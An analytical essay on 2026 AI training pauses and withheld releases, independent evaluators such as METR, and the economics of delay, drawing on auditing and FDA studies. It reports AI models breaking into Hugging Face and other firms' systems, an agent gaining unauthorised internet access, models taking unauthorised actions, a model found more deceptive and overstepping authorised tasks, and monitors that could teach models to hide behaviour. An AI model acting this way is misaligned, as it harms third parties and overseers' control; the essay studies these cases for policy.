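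Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge leaves a lot open, including what the evaluators may see. In November, Amodei called for a law that would require embedded evaluators at AI companies.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it were held to the standards that accountants must meet.

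Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which address part of the criticism by removing the company's veto over reports. A company that can't block a report has to consider the publicity if it throws the evaluators out. But reducing their access gradually would attract much less attention, so the evaluators should report any change in what they can see.

The shortage of staff is harder to fix. Six people each reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost thirteen working years to read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's automated scan flagged in its search for incidents. Anthropic had Claude read them. Outside evaluators will also have to rely on AI for most of the reading, preferably a model from a different developer, since Claude may share the blind spots of the models it is reviewing.

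The shortage and the social ties both arise because few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those people have worked at the same few companies or know people who work there. A strict ban on such ties would remove some of the most capable evaluators. Bans on holding shares in the company or depending on it for money would exclude much less expertise, and Anthropic says its evaluators should meet both conditions. Accenture seems a poor fit for that standard because it has a business partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients.

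More evaluators also mean more people who could leak secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a few of its own staff may see. This limits the damage that a careless conversation or a disloyal employee could do, but it also weakens the audit, because colleagues who can't see the evidence can't challenge its interpretation. Anthropic has decided that the risk of leaks is tolerable, and a rival that refuses embedded evaluators on these grounds would need to explain why its secrets are so much harder to protect than Anthropic's.

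### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Some of the best evidence on what happens when companies hire their own auditors comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many plants to commission a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted with 473 of these plants and the state's environmental regulator.

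About half of the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, the audits were nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when about 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditing firms working under both systems, so it came from the new rules rather than better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction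 at the dirtiest plants.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements. But it does show that ordinary professionals will misreport on a large scale when their client controls their income.

Payment is probably less of a problem for METR, a nonprofit that has long said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Selection is still a problem, because Anthropic chose METR and can choose someone else. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say over who reviews the risk reports, but this moves Anthropic only part of the way towards the Gujarat reform.

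The repeated measurements are harder to copy for AI. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant against a legal limit, but misalignment has no agreed unit and no limit to compare it with. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important, as well as access. Evaluators could start by having a second team rerun part of each audit on the same version of the model. Random assignment would also achieve little while only a handful of organisations can do the work.

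More auditors would ease the shortage, but competition among them could make them more lenient. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. The state capped the price of a test, which limited price competition, and drivers could choose their garage. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more of the cars they tested. These garages were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

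This study was observational, so although the researchers adjusted for differences between cars, the crowded and quiet areas could have differed in ways the data didn't capture. Still, the two results are consistent with each other and with what happened in Gujarat, where auditors who depended on the plants for business gave them the readings they wanted.

The lesson for AI depends on why a developer wants an audit. A driver only needs a certificate, so the garage's reputation doesn't matter to them. A developer that commissions an audit voluntarily wants people to believe the result, so it has some reason to choose an evaluator known for being tough. That reason weakens once developers must pass an audit to sell a model, because a certificate from the most lenient licensed auditor would then do just as well. If governments license many auditors and let developers choose among them, they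 could end up with the same problem New York had with its garages. Governments could avoid this by assigning auditors to developers, paying the auditors from a common fund and rechecking a sample of their work.

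## Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

An outside auditor can find a reason to stop, but in 2026 developers still decided whether to act on it. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training or held back a model more than once, though neither had a promise from its rivals to do the same. An early precedent is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse.

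The table lists the main cases in which a developer gave safety or security as its reason for a pause or withheld release. It leaves out delays due to weak performance or hardware shortages.

| What stopped | Why | How long | Cost the company stated | What changed before work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general release of Claude Mythos Preview (April) | A leap in hacking ability | About two months, until a similar model went on general sale | No figure | Safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model |
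| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release (announced in August) | Its models had broken into other companies' systems | Two weeks | "great cost and delays" from its new security standards | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run (August) | The break-in, and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking | Still on hold on August 18, with no end date | As above | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment first |
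| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning and some hacking tests (summer) | Its models had taken unauthorised actions | Several weeks for the training, with some of it still paused on August 31 | No figure, but about 150 engineers moved to other work | New monitoring and stronger sandboxes |
| OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models (September) | A model had gained unauthorised internet access | 11 days, from September 20 to October 1 | "a real competitive cost" | Controls in two separate layers |
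| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra (due in October) | Poor results in alignment tests | Shelved, with GPT-6.2 following in mid-November | No figure | OpenAI moved on to a later model |
| Anthropic's general release of new frontier models (November) | Misuse classifiers below its own standard | Until the classifiers improve | "costly delays" | Not resumed when announced |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run (November) | Security of the weights, and alignment | At least six weeks, until January | "substantial", with no figure | Anthropic must be satisfied with its progress |
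| Anthropic's use of each new frontier model to build stronger ones (November) | Concern about AI improving itself too fast | 14 days per model, as an experiment | No figure | The wait simply runs out |

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use it to secure their own software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the company launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on June 9, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

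April to June is only about two months, so the four that Amodei cites presumably began when the company had a working model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Anthropic therefore had a sound reason for caution, but it was also subsidising the model, so the restriction may have saved it money.

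### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. They also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name (Fortune, 2026). By the end of the month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the breach forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

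A second concern arose on August 7, when OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking in its safety framework. OpenAI had not released Astra, which had played no part in the breach. The company slowed the model's development and told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing progress on its own model because of its hacking capabilities. Anthropic's decision in April had only limited who could use a finished model.

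OpenAI gave details on August 18. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, though it did not say which two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. A significant number of Astra and hacking-related jobs were also on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, with priority given to safety research.

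The breach had exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company had focused on frontier training runs and its staff's use of frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every job in which a model used tools. It has since widened its monitoring, and it redesigned its network controls so that a single compromised job should not be enough to reach the internet.

OpenAI made these changes while expecting others to catch up. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

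OpenAI had launched Astra by September 11, about a month after slowing its development. The company had not announced a release date before the pause, so outsiders can't tell how late the launch was.

### Anthropic's less visible summer pause

While OpenAI's pause was in the news, Anthropic said it had no immediate need to pause as long as its safety guardrails were followed. On August 31, it disclosed that it had already stopped some of its work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after three incidents involving real systems, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

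Before restarting most of them, Anthropic built a classifier to monitor what its models did there. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags its behaviour during training may learn to hide that behaviour instead of stopping it. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it modified the classifier to avoid creating this incentive. The company had identified the problem, but that doesn't mean the modification works.

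The company also asked unreleased models to try to escape from its virtual machines so it could fix any weaknesses they found. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that Anthropic began blocking outgoing traffic by default on its computing clusters, reduced the number of accounts that could reach its model weights, and set new rules for outside testers.

About 150 product engineers at Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before resuming feature development. Postponing the features may have cost Anthropic more than the engineers' salaries did.

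These disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic, its closest rival, both paused part of their training that summer after similar incidents. At the time, Anthropic seemed to have carried on. It disclosed its pause only after most of the work had resumed, so OpenAI could not have been reassured by it. A developer that pauses in private may make its own models safer, but it gives its rivals no reason to pause too.

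### OpenAI's September stop and GPT-6.1

Altman wanted rival developers to join the next pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that he had discussed a voluntary joint pause at a staff meeting, though agreement looked difficult. Nine days later, one of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised internet access from a closed environment, and OpenAI paused without the other developers.

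OpenAI halted training, evaluations and tool use for its newest models until October 1. The Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and the company's service for outside programmers were unaffected.

The escape came less than five weeks after OpenAI had described its new safeguards, which could suggest that the company had resumed too early. But the response to the escape could also suggest that the safeguards did much of what OpenAI had built them to do. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, well inside the 30-minute target the company had set in August. OpenAI also considered this incident less serious than the earlier one.

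Both readings have some merit. Better monitoring probably limited the damage, but the training had not removed the behaviour, even though the reward system already penalised escapes of this kind. OpenAI blocked the route in two separate layers of its defences. It decided not to restart the training run involved and planned a new one with more alignment work. Abandoning a run wastes much of the computing power already spent on it, which adds to the losses from the idle days.

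OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that it had paused "at a real competitive cost". Developers rarely say so directly that stopping hurt their position against rivals. But OpenAI gave no figure, and it has some reason to emphasise the disadvantage of acting alone, because the same essay proposes safety standards that all developers would share.

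OpenAI also cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra during the September stop, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

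This is probably the year's clearest example of a company stopping a commercial release because of test results. OpenAI had planned a launch and had a strong reason to want another success after GPT-6, but it withheld GPT-6.1 before any customer could use it. However, an assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI might have withheld it even if it had cared only about its customers. The case is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI would withhold a model that customers liked but that endangered other people.

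### Anthropic's November delays

On November 30, Amodei announced several delays at Anthropic. One was a six-week delay to pretraining, the initial stage of training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) incorrectly treats this as a delay to a release. Anthropic separately halted general releases, with no fixed end date, until it improves its misuse classifiers, which it found were not good enough for more capable models. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model, which it did not name, while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

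The pretraining run was due to start in November and will now start in January at the earliest. Amodei wrote that the delay was "primarily" to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (quoted in Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). "Primarily" allows for other reasons, but Anthropic said that a security incident was not one of them. All the other training pauses in the table came after something had gone wrong.

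According to ABC News, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the American developers from one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If Anthropic lost six weeks of a six- to twelve-month lead over Chinese developers, that lead would shrink by 12% to 23%.

The AI Futures Project expects a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days in the group's model, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The main reason is presumably that Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods until January, then start pretraining with a better recipe.

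If Lifland is right, Anthropic has sacrificed less than a six-week delay would suggest. The delay could still be useful, since nobody can steal the weights of a model that doesn't exist yet, and Anthropic has six more weeks to secure the place where it will store them. The estimate of two or three days is for how much the delay slows AI progress, and slowing progress was not the delay's stated purpose.

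The 14-day wait is meant to slow progress. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, explains that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it for research to make later models more capable. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the old one. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays progress by 2.3 days. If the new model doubled their speed, the delay would be seven days.

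The wait therefore matters more as AI contributes more to research, and its effects accumulate because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout a period of rapid, AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He considers this more significant than the pretraining delay. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and presumably decides which models advance the frontier, so it could end the wait or apply it narrowly. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait.

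### What rivals released meanwhile

Google released models quickly while OpenAI and Anthropic were dealing with these problems. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Neon, released on November 18, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Those seven weeks began around the end of September, just as OpenAI's 11-day stop was ending.

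On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the same tester's index, although only selected users had access to it. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 that month. If it had done so, Google might not have taken first place.

Google's lead was brief. By the time Neon appeared, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were both ahead of it. Neon's advantage was its price. As a coding agent, it roughly matched Fable 5.2 at about half the cost per task.

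Google did not wait for its rivals, but these four releases don't show that it sped up because they had stopped. A model takes months to develop, so Google had probably begun work on most or all of the four before OpenAI's September pause. A response to that pause would be more likely to appear in Google's 2027 releases.

OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models between their pauses. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 followed in November. Customers of either company could easily have missed the pauses.

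### Whether the pauses cost lasting ground

OpenAI's summer pause had no obvious effect on its sales. When OpenAI released Astra, demand was so high that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, to preserve computing power for existing ones. At that point, a chip shortage was limiting OpenAI's sales more than the late release was.

The autumn is harder to interpret. OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November, and GPT-6.2 had a weak start. These are the most likely signs of a lasting loss, but the 11-day stop is unlikely to have caused them. It interrupted work on unreleased models, while October's revenue came from models already on sale.

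Shelving GPT-6.1 is a more plausible cause, because it left OpenAI without a new flagship from September to mid-November. But revenue did not jump when GPT-6.2 arrived. Customers may have been satisfied with GPT-6, moved to cheaper models, or found GPT-6.2 disappointing. In any of these cases, OpenAI would have faced much the same problem even if it had never paused anything.

Anthropic took in far more money than OpenAI in the third quarter, even with part of its training on hold and product engineers working on security. It might have earned more without those measures. Its shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it announced its November delays. The rise is weak evidence that investors approved, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and could have risen for other reasons. It is somewhat better evidence that investors didn't consider six weeks of delay a disaster.

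Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up "revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that it sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances outsiders can't easily see sometimes force its decisions. Anthropic could make Amodei's claim easier to check by naming the launches it has postponed and giving their original dates.

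For now, the two companies known to have stopped work still have the two leading models. That fits the argument that a developer can stop alone for a few weeks without falling behind. It is too early to judge the November delays, because their effect on sales won't be visible until the postponed models would have been earning money.

### Why they stopped, and who let them restart

These cases count against the claim that a developer facing competition cannot stop alone. OpenAI stopped alone twice in three months, with no agreement in place and Google and Anthropic close behind. In the simple model of a two-developer race, a developer in that position would normally keep going.

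A developer in a race has more reason to pause when the danger threatens the developer itself. An AI model that can break out of its test environment might damage the company's own systems, steal its secrets or expose it to lawsuits, so stopping to repair the environment is partly self-defence. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts this kind of self-interested pause.

The better evidence of restraint comes from Anthropic's restriction of Mythos and its November halt over misuse classifiers, because most of the harm in those cases would have fallen on people outside the company. Anthropic did not cite an accident as the reason for either decision. Both decisions concerned releases, though, and Anthropic could keep using the models for its own research, so it gave up less.

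The training pauses have a weaker record. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some people in the industry credited them to an open letter on pacing signed by AI company employees. Roon, a popular pseudonymous commentator on AI, welcomed the pauses but asked the companies to act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events". OpenAI's next pause, later that month, again followed an incident. Anthropic's pretraining delay is the first in the table to meet Roon's request.

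The companies also judged for themselves when it was safe to continue. Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the time it announced that METR would review its incidents. OpenAI ended its two-week pause before publishing its technical report on the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic will face the same decision in January. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress on safety and security, but the announcement set no measurable standard for either. METR's embedded evaluators may be able to tell whether the improvements are real, but Anthropic can start the run even if they object.

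## When a delay is worth its cost

Economics has a simple rule for decisions like the one Anthropic faces in January. A delay is worthwhile when the resulting reduction in the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the losses from waiting.

### The break-even test

Suppose a model might cause an accident that does $200 billion of damage. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

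If a delay lowers the chance of the $200 billion accident from 4% to 3%, it prevents $2 billion of harm on average. Most such delays would prevent nothing, but a few would prevent a disaster. A delay that costs $1 billion is therefore worth having.

The developer's own calculation gives a different result. Suppose it would bear only $20 billion of the damage, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. The same delay would then save it $0.2 billion and cost it $1 billion, so it would ship the model.

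The table shows how far a $1 billion delay must lower the probability of harm to be worth its cost.

| Size of the harm | Reduction needed if all the harm counts | Reduction needed if the developer bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 5 percentage points | 50 percentage points |
| $200 billion | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| $2 trillion | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |

The last figure in the table overstates how much of the harm the developer would bear. A tenth of $2 trillion is $200 billion, but a company can't lose more than it is worth, so its share shrinks as the harm grows.

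For a $200 billion harm, any delay that lowers the probability by between 0.5 and 5 percentage points is good for society but bad for the developer. Someone other than the developer therefore has to insist on checks, which is the externality argument for requiring them. Lifland accepts this argument. He expects government decisions to block a model to be contested and often flawed, but he prefers them to trusting companies to "accurately weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities".

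The gap may be wider than the table shows, because much of what a developer loses by waiting alone goes to its rivals. If rivals gain $800 million of the $1 billion, society loses only $200 million, and a reduction of 0.1 points is enough to make the delay worthwhile for society.

Nobody can measure a change of half a percentage point in the risk from a model, so the test is more useful in reverse. A developer can start with the cost of the delay and the size of the harm, work out how much the risk would have to fall to justify the delay, and then ask whether the planned work could plausibly achieve that. Repairing a classifier that testers get past every time might well reduce the risk enough, but repeating a quiz that every model now passes would not.

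The test is also hard to apply when the potential harm is very large. For a harm of $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, a delay costing $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by only one in 100,000. No one could tell whether a delay had done this, had no effect, or had slightly raised the risk by helping a careless rival. People who fear the largest harms therefore still have to explain how a particular delay would make those harms less likely.

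### When a release can't be undone

If a developer waits, it can still decide next month whether to release a model, a choice it loses once the model is out. A simple cost-benefit comparison leaves out the value of keeping that choice.

Suppose a new model is worth $10 billion to society if it is safe and does $40 billion of damage if it is dangerous. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, so releasing it now is worth $5 billion on average. Suppose also that three more months of testing would cost $1 billion and reveal whether the model is dangerous. The developer would then release it only if it was safe, and waiting would be worth $8 billion on average.

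| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Release now | $5 billion |
| Wait for a test that catches every dangerous model | $8 billion |
| Wait for a test that catches half of them | $6 billion |
| Wait for a test that catches half and wrongly blocks a tenth of safe models | $5.1 billion |
| Wait, but run no test | $4 billion |
| Release now, with the option of withdrawing the model before it does more than $4 billion of damage | $8.6 billion |

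Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. Delaying a release to test a model has option value even if the test is mediocre, though false alarms remove most of it. The delay has no option value if the developer can easily withdraw the model after release, because releasing it is then the best way to learn about it.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in hours, although it can't reverse what the model has already done. It can never recall weights it has published for anyone to download. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would soon resume publishing some of its models. On chemical and biological weapons, he argued that there are few precedents to show how likely the danger is, and that developers should change strategy if harmful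 examples begin to appear. This plan is workable for a model that stays on Meta's computers. If Meta had published the weights, it could hold back its next model after the first harmful example, but it couldn't recall the model that caused it.

Developers also make irreversible choices before release. If someone steals a copy of a model's weights, the developer can't get it back, and the OpenAI models that broke into other companies' systems did so during testing. The case for waiting to learn more therefore applies to training and internal use whenever a mistake could cause harm outside the company.

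### What the time is for

Waiting without running a test was the worst choice in the table. A delay is worth little unless it produces safety work, or information that could change the decision.

Amodei explained in September why he had come to support slowing down. He wrote that the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that let researchers find out what goes wrong and test remedies. If slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk.

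He is surely right that there is more to study now. The break-ins of 2026 exposed faults in sandboxes and monitoring that no experiment on a 2023 model would have revealed. But he is too dismissive of what an earlier delay could have done. Laboratory trials of weapons advice, stronger protection for model weights and new laws all take a long time, and a delay in 2023 could have helped with all three, regardless of what researchers could learn from that year's models.

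The change of view also suits a company that was behind in 2023 and is now among the leaders. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, suggests that calls for pacing may be sincere, but that a slowdown would also help the leading developers strategically by giving them time to reduce imbalances that rapid advances in their models have created. If so, a slowdown that everyone joined would cost them less than they imply, which is a reason to check their estimates. The cost to society would be lower only if it weren't shifted to customers.

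OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, another senior figure at a leading company, holds a similar view to Amodei's. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as believing that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

When to delay is harder to decide. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the AI they build at the next stage won't destroy humanity. On this view, time saved at an early stage doesn't make up for rushing a later one. The essay also strongly emphasizes AI that can do alignment research. If such AI makes each week of safety work more productive, a developer might get more safety work done during a month's delay next year than during a month's delay now.

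A developer that saves its delay for later must still have a lead when that time comes. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use up its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, and many experiments take longer than that to design and run, let alone repeat. It looks safer to delay for some time now, while the models are dangerous enough to learn from but not yet dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

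### What happened to hurried drug reviews

Sometimes a delay only has to give the people running a check enough time to finish it properly. American drug regulation provides some evidence of what happens when they are rushed.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has agreed to decide quickly in return. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide 90% of applications for new drugs within ten months. The fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on these reviews that year.

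Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, examined whether the deadlines affected safety. They compared drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005 with the other drugs it approved in that period. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if, after approval, it left the market completely or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label.

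Carpenter's team first reported that 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline had safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. The FDA then found mistakes in the team's data. Carpenter admitted that the team had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. The near-deadline rate was therefore three times the rate for other drugs, down from nearly five times in the original figures.

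These percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. By a simple calculation, chance alone would still produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. If the near-deadline drugs had done as well as the others, about four of them would have had serious problems, so the deadlines may account for nine of the 13.

"May" is needed because the FDA didn't assign drugs to the two groups at random. Drugs that raise awkward questions take longer to review, so those decided near the deadline could have been riskier to begin with. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger follow-up analysis, found that decisions pile up before deadlines, which supports the idea that reviewers were working to a date. It also linked the deadlines to later safety problems, a result that *Time Enough for Safety*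 (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) disputed. Nardinelli, who had also responded to the first study, was an FDA economist, so he knew the reviews in detail but also had a reason to defend the agency.

The comparison with AI is loose. An FDA reviewer doesn't lose sales by missing a deadline, so the pressure on a developer's own testers is probably greater. A drug reviewer also has months of data from trials on people, and the agency can add a warning or withdraw the drug if approving it turns out to be a mistake. Nobody has followed a few hundred AI models after release to see which ones caused harm. We can't estimate from the study how much risk an extra week of testing an AI model would remove.

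It does suggest that how a check ends can matter as well as how long it lasts. A long review with a fixed end date can still finish in a rush. If a developer announces a launch date before testing the model, its testers are in much the same position as FDA staff in the ninth month. Anthropic's 14-day wait has the same weakness, because it ends on a set date whether or not anyone has learned anything. A delay that ends when testers have answered a stated question avoids this problem, though managers may then be tempted to declare the question answered too early.

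### A year or two, or many years

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei is asking for far too little. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe that researchers, even with help from AI, are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Because the US lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, he concludes that the world probably needs an international agreement.

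The group would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei's own proposals would produce a much shorter delay than the year or two he says would help. He wants the law to impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much stronger model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait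 substantially, which it would have to do to reach a year or two if these estimates are roughly right.

Critics are more critical of the 14-day delay that Anthropic has actually adopted. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only sensible thing is to stop. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude remain once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, so the delays would total 12 weeks.

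Both sides are guessing how long alignment will take, since nobody can predict when an unsolved problem will be solved. METR's finding that Anthropic couldn't rule out misalignment in its current models fits the pessimists' view better, but it is based on the evidence available this year and doesn't show how fast that evidence could improve.

People who disagree about how much safety research a delay would allow them to finish can still agree on a short one. Suppose the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is 20%. An optimist thinks one extra year of research would cut that chance to 10%, while a pessimist thinks it would fall only to 18%, because most of the work would remain. The year is worth $1 trillion to the optimist and $200 billion to the pessimist, so both should want it if it costs less than $200 billion. At the end of the year, the optimist may be ready to go on, but the pessimist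 would still see an 18% risk and want more time.

A delay can therefore be well worthwhile even if it doesn't make anyone safe. Lifland sees the 14-day wait this way. He calls its effect "non-negligible" if Anthropic maintains it throughout a period of rapid progress, and he also values it as practice.

### Treatments and growth that arrive later

Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI turns out to be as useful as its developers expect. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

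Suppose that more capable AI would eventually save a million lives a year. Delaying all of this by a month would result in about 83,000 deaths, which would be as irreversible as deaths in an accident. The delay would break even, on average, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed 100 million people by one in 1,200. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is fantasy would see no benefit to weigh against the 83,000 deaths.

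The economic objection to a delay is strongest when every developer waits at once. If new models would add $600 billion a year to the world's output, a month without them costs $50 billion. If the aim is to prevent a $200 billion accident, the delay is worth that cost only if it makes the accident at least 25 percentage points less likely, which is hard to believe. But a pandemic that killed a million people would do about $10 trillion of harm, if each life is valued at $10 million, close to the values American regulators use. Making that pandemic half a percentage point less likely would be enough to justify the month, so long delays across the whole industry make sense only as protection against very large harms.

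The losses should usually be smaller than these sums imply. Existing models keep working during a delay, so drug researchers lose only the improvement the next model would have brought. If Lifland is right that Anthropic's pretraining delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it presumably holds back useful ones by about as much. In that case the delay does little harm, though it also gives everyone else little extra time to prepare.

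Testing and approving treatments also takes time, and Zuckerberg wants the FDA to streamline both so that it can keep pace with AI's discoveries. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, delaying the next model by a month may not delay any patient's treatment. Without such a queue, new treatments would also arrive a month later.

Zuckerberg also argues that faster science is the long-term answer to risks from new science, which can be true if defences are ready before the threats. A model that helps to design both a pathogen and its vaccine doesn't protect anyone until a factory has made the vaccine, so there is a case for giving vaccine researchers the model some months before everyone else. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to software when it restricted the release of Mythos, although the company itself chose who got access.

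### Progress that piles up during a pause

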